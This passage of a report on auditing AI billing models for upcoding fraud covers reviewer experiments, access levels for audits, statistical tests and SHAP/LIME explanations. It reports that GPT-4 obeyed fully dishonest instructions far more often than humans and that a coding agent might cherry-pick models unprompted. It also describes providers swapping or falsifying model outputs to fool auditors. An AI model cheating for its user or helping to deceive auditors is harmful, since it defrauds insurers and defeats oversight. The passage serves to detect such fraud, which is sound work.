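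Insurers could probably make this comparison by auditing random charts from hospitals that use written rules and hospitals that use neural networks, as long as they adjusted for differences in patients, financial pressure and quality of review. Until someone does, the best evidence on recognition rates comes from experiments with human reviewers.

### Whether a clearer model helps reviewers

Experiments suggest that making a model more transparent can lower the recognition rate, although one would expect it to rise. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports the best-known of these. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the experiments varied whether the model used two features or eight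 and whether participants could see its formula.

Participants who saw the formula of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output but no better at deciding when to follow it. One test case was an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices.

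This may happen because a visible formula takes up attention that people would otherwise give to the apartment, as the later experiments suggest. Among participants who saw a note that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the clear and hidden models essentially disappeared. People also corrected the clear model better when they made their own estimates before seeing it. A hospital could therefore have reviewers choose a code from the chart before they see the model's choice. It could also flag charts with unusual combinations of findings.

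These participants were members of the public, and the main result concerns one very unusual apartment, but a more recent study found something similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. Showing these assessments made people accept correct advice more often, but the share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The harm occurred when the two assessments agreed, where participants overruled only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the assessments were hidden, even though agreement was unrelated to accuracy by design.

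Written explanations improved decisions overall in that experiment because they led people to accept more advice from a system that was usually right, but they did not help people spot its errors. That trade-off is a bad one for a payment-trained billing model, because its errors all favour the hospital. If an explanation makes reviewers more trusting in general, they will approve more false codes.

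Professionals may be no better protected than the public. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI system that came with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The fall may be due more to the biased advice than to the explanations. Some reviewers may not even look at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this was wrong.

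There is also evidence that explanations help, some of it from a task closer to fraud. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive text, and found that all three kinds of explanation it examined reliably improved their decisions. People were poor at this task on their own, so the explanations could give them information they didn't already have.

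Explanations may also help when they warn about a specific fault. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a display of how ethnically biased the model was. With the display, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone. But adding the display to the advice made only a marginal difference to fairness, so much of the improvement may have come from the advice, which the researchers had balanced between groups. The bias figures were also simulated, so the study doesn't show that an auditor could have measured such a bias in a real model.

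The experiments suggest that reviewers benefit much more from information they can use to check a case than from a general view of how the model works. A hospital reviewer would probably learn little from seeing the weight on every input. It would be more useful to know that the model gives code A to every patient who needed oxygen overnight, and that only 20% of a checked sample had severe pneumonia. None of these studies involved people checking bills for fraud, so it is uncertain how much this information would improve recognition in a hospital.

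### Cheating through a vague goal

A hard-to-read model may also affect the people who give it instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested honesty with a die-roll task. Participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled.

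Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Two studies, with 597 and 801 people, produced very similar results.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
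| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The last figure needs some care because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. According to a summary of the same name by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated by setting a goal cheated as much as possible. The general pattern is still striking and closely resembles the choice between writing billing rules and training a model on payment.

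This is weak evidence that opacity causes fraud, because when a separate group looked at the sets of training examples, their most common predictions of what the machine would do were accurate. Köbis and colleagues argue that the vaguer methods let people get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it, which makes it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest. In the fraud triangle this is rationalization more than opportunity. An auditor should therefore look at how people instruct a model as well as how readable it is, because a manager could use the goal "maximize payment" as cover for fraud even if the resulting model had only eight inputs.

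Replacing people with machines can also remove a check on fraud. In a later study, participants wrote instructions for either a human or a language model to carry out. Human agents obeyed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, even though obeying earned them a bonus, while GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models tested are now old, and specific prohibitions on cheating reduced their compliance. Still, a hospital that replaces its human coders may lose people who would have refused to inflate a bill. That would weaken oversight even if everyone understood exactly how the model worked.

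### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between transparency and oversight. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs and use them properly. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override an output or stop the system. Providers must comply with both articles, so adding a stop button doesn't make up for an uninterpretable system.

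The two duties still overlap, because Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly and to be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This matches the detection arithmetic, in which a review achieves little if the reviewer can't recognise a false claim.

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. A model that assigns billing codes may fall outside both groups. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes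 public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, but it doesn't specifically mention a hospital's bills to insurers.

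## Testing a model through its outputs and records

An auditor can learn a great deal about a billing system without knowing how it works. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes* (2020) describes how the US health department's inspector general audited hospital claims with a code for severe malnutrition, which can raise what Medicare pays. The auditors drew 200 claims at random from 224,175 and had specialists compare each one with the patient's medical record. Hospitals had used the code correctly on only 27. On 164 of the others, the mistake changed the payment, for a net overpayment of $914,128. That averages about $4,571 per sampled claim, which gives an estimate of $1.02 billion for all 224,175.

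The patients' records showed whether the codes were right, so nobody had to find out why a coder or a piece of software had chosen them.

### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor may see. Black-box access lets the auditor only submit inputs to a model and see its outputs. With it, an insurer's auditor could submit an altered version of a real patient's chart and see whether the billing model assigns a different code.

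White-box access is permission to inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. If the model is a simple weighted sum, the auditor could read the weight on the patient's insurer. If it is a neural network, the auditor could use its internal computations to search for charts that produce inflated codes, which is usually much faster than guessing. Casper and colleagues call intermediate levels of access grey-box. For example, an auditor who sees the model's score for every code could notice that the score for code A rises when the insurer changes, even if code B still scores highest.

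Outside-the-box access covers the records about a model, such as its training data, objective, test results and change logs. These records could show that the engineers rewarded the billing model based on how much insurers paid, which an auditor couldn't learn from any single bill.

The malnutrition audit required only the bills and the patients' records, and used none of the three. An insurer with a contractual right to see charts can therefore run the same kind of audit even if the vendor refuses to discuss its model.

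Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum, because its results are about the particular model under audit. The same training data or objective can produce many different models, so documents alone can't establish how one of them behaves. Casper and colleagues emphasise that nobody can try every possible input, and that developers who know the test cases can change the model's answers to them. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests often need supplementing, which narrows the disagreement. A fraud investigator will usually want the model's outputs as evidence of what it does and records as evidence of what people did.

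### Recoding a sample of charts

Suppose, with invented figures, that independent coders recode 400 of the hospital's charts, chosen at random, without seeing the model's codes. They conclude that the model upcoded 48 of them, or 12%. At comparable hospitals with human coders the figure is 6%. The auditor has to decide whether bad luck in choosing the charts could explain the difference:

z = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 5

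The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically differ from 6% by chance in samples of 400. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the result is five standard errors above the benchmark. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 audits.

Cen and Alur compare this kind of test to a legal procedure. The auditor starts from a presumption, here that the model upcodes no more than the benchmark, and must produce enough evidence to overturn it. The threshold determines how often the auditor accuses an innocent party. An insurer that acted whenever z exceeded 2 would wrongly accuse about 23 of every 1,000 hospitals that matched the benchmark, so an insurer that audits many hospitals should set the threshold higher.

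The benchmark is usually the weak point. If the 6% also comes from a sample of 400 charts, it has its own margin of error and z falls to about 3. If the comparison hospitals treat simpler cases, some of the gap comes from this hospital's harder charts. The hospital's own rate before it adopted the model may be a fairer comparison, if its patients and the coding rules haven't changed much.

The sample should also include charts with lower-paying codes. The malnutrition audit looked only at claims with the higher-paying code, so it could not detect patients whose severe malnutrition the hospitals had failed to bill. If the coders find 48 codes that are too high and 44 that are too low, the model is inaccurate, but its errors don't much favour the hospital. If they find 48 too high and only 4 too low, that is much more suspicious.

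### Changing only the payer

An auditor with black-box access can test whether the model's codes depend on the insurer by submitting the same chart twice with only the insurer's name changed. The codes should match, because a patient's illness doesn't depend on who pays for the treatment.

Suppose the auditor does this with 500 charts, using one insurer that rarely objects to code A and one that often does. The model gives the same code both times for 460 charts. For 36 it assigns code A only under the lenient insurer, and for 4 only under the strict one. If the changes favoured neither insurer, the 40 charts would split roughly evenly. The standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only those 40:

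z = (36 − 4) / √(36 + 4) ≈ 5

If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single changed code proves that the insurer's name can affect the result. The calculation also shows that the changes systematically favour the lenient insurer.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of the two insurers' actual bills, because their patients may differ in age and health. It also takes little work, since nobody has to decide which code was right. But without the right codes, the auditor can't tell how much the hospital has overcharged. The model might be upcoding the lenient insurer's patients or undercoding the strict insurer's, and the auditor would have to have the 40 charts recoded to find out which. The auditor should also check whether either insurer has billing rules that require a different code.

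A clean result is harder to interpret because the model might ignore the insurer's name but respond to something correlated with it, such as the patient's age, since most people over 65 in the US have Medicare. The auditor could also vary age, but a chart with enough altered details stops resembling any real patient's, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real bills. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased.

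### When false codes are rare

Random samples work well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a proportion p of claims have false codes, the chance that a random sample of n claims includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in every 10,000 claims has a false code, a sample of 400 claims has about a 4% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 claims. At the $40 a chart assumed earlier, the small sample costs $16,000 and the large one $1.2 million. If all 400 charts are clean, the auditor can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 1 in 130 codes are false.

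A fault this rare may not matter much at a single hospital. If the model codes 20,000 charts a month and each false code A brings in an extra $5,000, the fault adds about $10,000 a month to the hospital's bills, which hardly justifies a $1.2 million audit. But if the vendor has sold the same model to 1,000 such hospitals, the fault adds $10 million a month, and no hospital is likely to find it by checking its own bills.

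Auditors can improve their chances of finding false codes by sampling where they expect them. If all the false codes come from a ward that treats one patient in 100, and 1% of that ward's codes are false, then a sample of about 300 of its charts has a 95% chance of including one. The inspector general also samples this way. HHS OIG's *Sarasota Memorial Hospital Received At Least $12.1 Million in Medicare Overpayments* (2026) describes an audit of a Florida hospital that had submitted more than 470,000 claims over two years. Auditors used data analysis to pick out 5,654 claims in areas where earlier audits had found problems, then sampled 100 of them and found that 26 broke Medicare's rules. In an audit of the insurer Humana, the inspector general checked 30 cases of each of eight high-risk diagnoses, such as stroke and heart attack. According to WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare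 Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), 218 of the 240 codes lacked adequate support in the medical records.

HHS OIG points out in the Sarasota audit that these high error rates describe the risk areas, not the organisation's billing as a whole. Targeting also relies on knowing where people have gone wrong before. A trained model may learn a pattern that no human coder ever followed, and the list of risk areas may not include it.

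Software can run the paired test on 30,000 charts, so the auditor doesn't have to pay a coder to read them. In the earlier example, the model inflates a bill only when a particular insurer, ward and phrase in the notes occur together. Submitting every chart under each insurer in turn would expose the fault in any chart with that ward and phrase, whichever insurer the patient really had. But the auditor has to think of varying the insurer, and this test would miss the fault in a model that responds only to the ward and the phrase.

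### What records add

The records can tell an auditor what to vary. If the training objective is payment, for instance, the insurer is an obvious choice.

A model's objective can give an auditor useful information even when its effects are hard to see in the outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose system for ranking posts around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This unintentionally promoted emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outside auditor who had read the objective in 2017 could have asked the company to justify the fivefold weight, though the auditor could not have predicted the result from that number alone.

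Change logs help auditors date a problem. If the share of bills with code A jumps in March and the log shows that the vendor retrained the model on payment data at the end of February, the auditor has a likely cause to investigate. If the log has no entry for that period, someone may have changed the model without recording it. Zweers and colleagues list undocumented updates among the signs of fraud in AI systems.

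Internal test results show what the developers knew. A vendor that measured 12% upcoding before launch and released the model anyway is in a very different position from one that never measured it, though the second may have been reckless. Casper and colleagues note that these results also help auditors choose tests that the developers didn't run.

Rejected versions of the model can be just as useful. Suppose the vendor trained 20 versions that were all about 95% accurate, then sold the hospital the one that assigned code A most often. That version would look normal on its own, but an auditor who compared it with the other 19 would see that the vendor had a choice. The auditor could then ask how the vendor chose.

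Vendors have some reason to resist such requests. Cen and Alur describe the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. But financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements, and Casper and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work under similar terms or inspect the material at the developer's offices.

### Edited and cherry-picked models

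Choosing among 20 equally accurate versions is an example of what *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) calls soft manipulation, in which a developer trains many defensible models and keeps the one whose outputs best suit the developer. In hard manipulation, the developer directly edits a finished model's parameters. The table gives the paper's assessment of when an auditor could identify each type.

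| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not identified | Not identified |
| The same, plus black-box testing | Not identified | Not identified |
| The same, plus training data and code | Identified | Not identified |
| The same, plus a pre-registered plan | Identified | Identified |

Training data and code expose an edited model because the disclosed process produces a different, unedited one. But they don't expose cherry-picking, since the chosen model does result from the disclosed process and the developer has only left out the others. Pre-registration guards against cherry-picking by making the developer commit in advance to which models it will train and how it will choose among them. The assessment assumes that developers will describe their work vaguely but won't risk the penalties for outright lies.

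Chou and colleagues measured how many decisions cherry-picking a model could change in four public datasets about credit, income and reoffending. They looked for models whose prediction error was at most 1% worse than that of a model chosen in good faith. Such a model could reverse the decision for between 4.6% and 48.5% of people, depending on the dataset. When the models also had to do well on several other measures, the range fell to between 3.4% and 35.0%.

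Those figures overstate the threat to an insurer, because reversing each person's decision may need a different model, whereas a hospital uses one model for everyone and its gain depends on the total across patients. Another experiment offers a closer comparison. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The model chosen in good faith gave an estimate of 32%. Cherry-picked models gave estimates from −11% to 48%, or from 1% to 32% with the extra measures. The choice of model can therefore change a total substantially too, although none of these experiments involved medical bills, and all used tabular data rather than doctors' notes.

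"Not identified" in the table means the auditor can't tell that anyone manipulated the model. But the false codes are still on the bills, where an independent coder can find them.

Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in ten settings, including insurance, hiring and bank lending but not hospital billing. None required pre-registration. They acknowledge that pre-registration suits a single analysis, such as expert evidence for a trial, better than a product that its maker keeps updating. They add that cherry-picking may not need a dishonest person, because an AI coding agent told to improve some measure could do it unprompted. A hospital that asked such an agent for an accurate model that would bring in the most revenue might get a cherry-picked one without realising it had asked for one.

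### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

All of these tests can fail if the vendor shows the auditor one model and runs another. Volkswagen's cars similarly passed laboratory tests by behaving differently there than on the road. Cen and Alur list as an advantage of black-box audits that their results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the provider uses the deployed model to answer the auditor's queries and does not alter its outputs.

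Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters found that Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam advertisements than other search terms would have shown them. Audit findings can also misrepresent a platform when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

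The simplest check is to compare files. Software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the model's file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. The auditor can compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model on the hospital's billing server. A match shows that the two files are identical, but other software could still change the codes before they reach the bill.

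A second check can detect whether the vendor substituted a corrected model for the audit. The auditor takes 400 charts that the hospital has already billed, runs them through the tested model and compares the new codes with the ones on the bills. The payment-trained model in the earlier example made 800 errors in 20,000 charts, so a corrected model would produce different codes for about 16 of the 400. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a human coder who overruled the model, and the hospital's log should show which ones. The check works only if the hospital has kept the model version it used when it billed those charts. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions so that people can judge a disputed decision by the model that made it.

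### Concealing which queries count

If the model runs on the vendor's own server, the vendor can see each query arrive and may be able to recognise an audit. The vendor needs to change very few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who sends 400 queries, divided equally between two groups, and measures the gap in how often the model decides in each group's favour. The vendor can hide one percentage point of that gap by falsifying only two answers. A difference in how often two insurers' patients receive code A is the same kind of gap.

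Their proposal, published in August 2026, hides from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The two sides first agree on a large set of cases, and the provider must record and commit to an answer for each. The auditor then reads a random selection through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one it was. Because the provider can't tell which answers the auditor will read, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing.

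A provider that falsifies more answers is easier to catch, because the auditor can include cases for which it already knows the deployed model's answer and check for discrepancies. For a billing model, these could be charts that the hospital has already billed. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a provider trying to hide half of a racial gap in predictions of reoffending. In an ordinary audit, the provider would have to falsify 39 answers, and an auditor with 50 known cases would have a 68% chance of catching it. With concealed queries, it would have to falsify 156, and the chance would rise to 90%. But in a dataset on hate speech, where the gap was tiny and one group was small, concealment raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

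The method is presented as a proof of concept, worked out in detail only for fairness audits. The provider still knows the full set of cases, so it could falsify answers to all of them and hope that none of the known cases exposes the falsification. The set also has to resemble the model's real work. If it contains no charts from the ward where the false codes occur, concealing the queries won't help.

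### What outputs can't settle

Suppose the model passes all the checks on its identity and the recoding still finds twice the expected rate of upcoding. The vendor may have trained it on payment, or trained it to imitate human coders who had been upcoding for years. The software that reads the charts might also be mistaking "no ventilator" for "ventilator". Any of the three could produce the 12% rate. A paired test can narrow the possibilities, since misreading charts wouldn't by itself make the model's code change with the insurer. But the test can't show why the vendor included the insurer as an input, which may have been to follow insurers' differing rules on documentation.

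The inspector general's audits have the same limitation with human coders. HHS OIG's *Lehigh Valley Hospital Received At Least $17.8 Million in Medicare Overpayments* found errors in 38 of 100 sampled claims and attributed them mainly to the hospital's inconsistent use of its own written procedures. The charts could show that the claims were wrong, but explaining why also required knowing the procedures. The hospital disagreed with most of the findings.

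Cen and Alur observe that black-box audits can't reveal what developers intended, so the auditor has to look for evidence of intent in the records. But the records are unlikely to show which details in a patient's chart the model has learned to treat as a reason for code A, because the engineers may never have known. The auditor can learn this only by examining how the model uses its inputs.

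## Using explanation tools on a scoring model

Post-hoc explanation tools are separate methods that produce a simplified account of a model's behaviour after training. They can help an auditor see how the model uses its inputs without reading its parameters. Four common tools suit models that score structured records, which have a fixed list of inputs such as age, oxygen reading and insurer. All four can work with black-box access and a set of typical records, so they extend the output tests an auditor would run anyway.

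| Tool | Fraud question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| SHAP | How much of this patient's score comes from the payment rate? |
| LIME | Would a slightly different payment rate change the score of a patient like this one? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change to the record would have produced the cheaper code? |
| Partial dependence | Across all patients, does the score rise with the payment rate? |

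Suppose a version of the hospital's billing model uses structured records to predict the chance that a stay warrants a severe code. Its inputs include a clinical severity score and the payment rate, which is what the patient's insurer pays for that code.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it.

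With invented figures, take a very ill patient whose insurer pays well. The model puts the chance of a severe code at 0.80.

| Inputs used | Predicted chance of a severe code |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Clinical severity only | 0.50 |
| Payment rate only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Most models can't run with an input left blank, so the software fills the gap with values from reference records, such as those of 1,000 other patients, and averages the model's predictions. Here, 0.20 is the average prediction for the reference patients, and 0.50 is the average when each of them is given this patient's severity but keeps their own payment rate.

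How much an input adds depends on which input comes first. Severity adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after the payment rate. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

severity = ½ × (0.50 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.35

payment rate = ½ × (0.40 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.25

The starting value of 0.20 plus the two attributions gives the prediction of 0.80. For a model with n inputs, the attribution to input i is:

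φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when those inputs have the patient's values. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is ½ for each set.

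Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods whose attributions add up in this way, only this formula is also consistent. Consistency means that if an update makes an input contribute more in every combination, that input's attribution can't fall. This helps an auditor compare two versions of a billing model on the same reference records.

The amount of computation grows quickly, because the number of combinations doubles with every input and passes a million at 20 inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so software usually estimates them from a sample of combinations. Exact values are easy to compute for a weighted sum. If the inputs are independent, each attribution is the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average.

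### What the payment figure means

The 0.25 is a warning because what an insurer pays should not affect which illness a patient has. It doesn't show that the code is wrong, since the patient is very ill and an independent coder might choose the same code. There may also be an innocent reason for the 0.25. If the best-paying insurer covers the oldest patients and the records omit age, the model may be using the payment rate as a rough guide to age.

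SHAP attributes 0.25 of the score to the payment rate, but removing that input would lower the score by 0.30. For a patient this ill, the average prediction is 0.80 at this insurer's rate and 0.50 when the payment rate varies. The two inputs raise the score by 0.10 more together than they do separately, and SHAP splits this extra amount equally between them. An investigator who reports only the attribution should call it a share of the score, not the effect of removing the input.

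### LIME, counterfactuals and partial dependence

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which approximates a complex model near a single record. LIME makes many altered copies of the record, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to those scores, giving the most influence to the copies most similar to the original. If the payment rate has a large weight in this sum, the model is probably sensitive to it for patients like this one.

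LIME can miss an effect that SHAP would pick up. Suppose the model adds to the score whenever the payment rate exceeds $10,000, and this patient's insurer pays $12,000. If the altered copies all have rates between $11,500 and $12,500, they all get the same addition, so the payment rate appears not to matter. LIME's result also depends on which copies the software draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this kind of uncertainty, so an auditor should run LIME several times and be wary of an input that appears only in some runs.

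A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to a record that would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. For example, the patient might have received the cheaper code if the insurer had paid $9,500 instead of $12,000. An auditor could easily explain that finding to a court, and a hospital would have difficulty defending it. But another small change, such as a slightly better oxygen reading, might have had the same effect. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the explanation software compares dollars with oxygen readings, and most software stops at the first reasonably close answer. An explanation that mentions only oxygen therefore doesn't rule out an effect from the payment rate. The auditor can avoid this problem by restricting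 the search to inputs that should have no effect on the code.

Partial dependence covers all the patients at once. To calculate it, the software gives every patient the same payment rate r, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the model's scores:

PD(r) = (1/n) × Σ f(r, other inputs of patient i)

It then repeats this for other rates. Suppose the average score is 0.12 at $7,000, 0.14 at $9,000 and 0.40 at $12,000 (the "payment rate only" value from the SHAP example). If the model ignored payment, the three averages would be equal. The auditor can use the jump between $9,000 and $12,000 to decide which bills to examine first.

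An average can also hide an effect. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a textbook chapter, points out that the curve can be flat when an input raises the score for half the records and lowers it for the other half. A model that favours expensive codes on one ward and cheap ones on another could therefore appear to favour neither. The chapter suggests plotting a separate curve for each record, and an auditor could then group these curves by ward.

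### Choosing a summary by the suspected motive

A model with 500 inputs produces 500 attributions for every bill, so an auditor has to decide which ones to read. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows that choosing the few inputs that matter most on average can be a poor approach for someone who suspects a conflict of interest.

Blattner and colleagues describe a regulator who oversees a lender's credit-scoring model. The model is too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so the regulator sees only a summary, which is the weighted sum of a few inputs that best approximates the model's scores. The regulator can dictate the weights in this summary. In their analysis, a self-interested lender would comply with those weights but follow its own preferences in everything the summary leaves out.

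Blattner and colleagues give the example of a manager who scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CV. If the company sees only how the score depends on degrees, it can control how the manager treats degrees but not gaps. Women may still do worse if they have more gaps. Blattner and colleagues also mention an insurer worried that a hospital's model overestimates the risk of heart attacks, leading to costly, unnecessary tests. This is similar to the billing case, though it need not involve deception.

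They compare two ways of choosing the inputs for the summary. An "agnostic" summary uses the inputs that explain as much as possible of the model's average behaviour. A "targeted" summary uses the inputs that best explain the difference between what the lender wants and what the regulator wants. They prove that the targeted summary is better for the regulator when the two want different predictions from the same data.

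The test used about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay. The lender wanted accurate predictions, while the regulator also wanted a smaller gap between minority and other applicants. No model had access to group membership. Each summary used five variables. The table gives results for files not used in training, assuming that the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment.

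| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average score gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no oversight | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five inputs, lender's preferred weights | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five inputs, regulator's preferred weights | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

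The approval gap fell from about 4.5 points to 0.9 with the agnostic summary and to almost nothing with the targeted one. The targeted summary made the predictions only slightly less accurate. Two of the five variables appeared in both summaries. The agnostic summary's other variables described past trouble with debt, such as the share of accounts on which a person had ever fallen behind. The targeted summary included the average credit card limit, which predicts repayment less well but group membership better.

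The advantage of targeting looks smaller in the scores than in the approvals. Scores differed by 4.0 points on average under the targeted summary, compared with 4.6 under the agnostic one, so the near-zero figure may depend partly on the 85% cut-off. Most of the improvement came from having either summary. In a second test, where the regulator was worried about losses in a recession, the two summaries did about equally well. Past debt trouble predicted both ordinary and recession defaults well, so the agnostic summary already covered much of what the regulator cared about.

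Targeting therefore matters most when the suspected motive has little to do with what drives most of the scores. This is likely in a hospital, where illness should account for most of the variation in scores. If the payment rate adds 0.25 to the score on one bill in 20 and nothing on the others, its average contribution is 0.0125. It could easily be missing from a list of the five most important inputs, even though the investigator needs to see it.

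An investigator should choose the explanation according to the suspected motive. If the motive is revenue, they should examine the payment rate, the insurer and any inputs that could stand in for them, such as the ward. If the hospital might instead want its patients to look sicker so that its death rate seems less alarming, they should examine the diagnoses that raise a patient's expected risk of death.

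Independent recoding allows a more direct version of this approach. For each recoded chart, the auditor subtracts the coder's verdict (1 for severe, 0 for not severe) from the model's score, then fits a weighted sum of a few variables to the differences. If the payment rate has a large positive weight, the model's errors tend to lean further toward "severe" as the payment rate rises. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly proposes using patterns of errors to detect a conflict between the interests of whoever runs an algorithm and those of the people it is supposed to serve. It argues that useful disclosure is possible even when nobody can interpret the algorithm.

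The regulator in the credit study has advantages that most fraud investigators would lack. It knows what the conflict of interest is and receives an accurate summary, and the lender doesn't lie. A fraud investigator may suspect the wrong motive, and a targeted summary could then miss the fraud.

### Why the reference records matter

A SHAP attribution compares a record with a set of reference records, so it depends on which references are used. In the two-input example, the references were patients with various insurers. If the auditor uses only patients whose insurers pay the same rate as this patient's, and who otherwise resemble the original references, the starting value becomes 0.40. Severity then receives 0.40 and the payment rate receives zero.

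Both calculations are correct. The second compares the patient with others at the same rate, so it can't show any effect of the rate. An auditor looking for payment-driven coding needs reference patients from a range of insurers, and should state which patients they used.

### When inputs are correlated

Correlated inputs cause a more difficult problem. Suppose a model uses only severity and ignores the payment rate, but patients with well-paying insurers tend to be sicker. The average score is 0.20 for all patients and 0.30 for those with well-paying insurers. This patient has a well-paying insurer and scores 0.50. One version of SHAP preserves the correlation when it fills in missing inputs. Adding the payment rate before severity raises the expected score by 0.10, and adding it after severity changes nothing. SHAP averages the two and attributes 0.05 to the payment rate, although the model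 never uses it.

The other version fills in each missing input without regard to the correlation, and gives the payment rate an importance of zero. Most people use this version, but it may test the model on records that could hardly exist, such as a newborn with the usual insurance of a 75-year-old. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes both problems and argues that each version is right for a different question.

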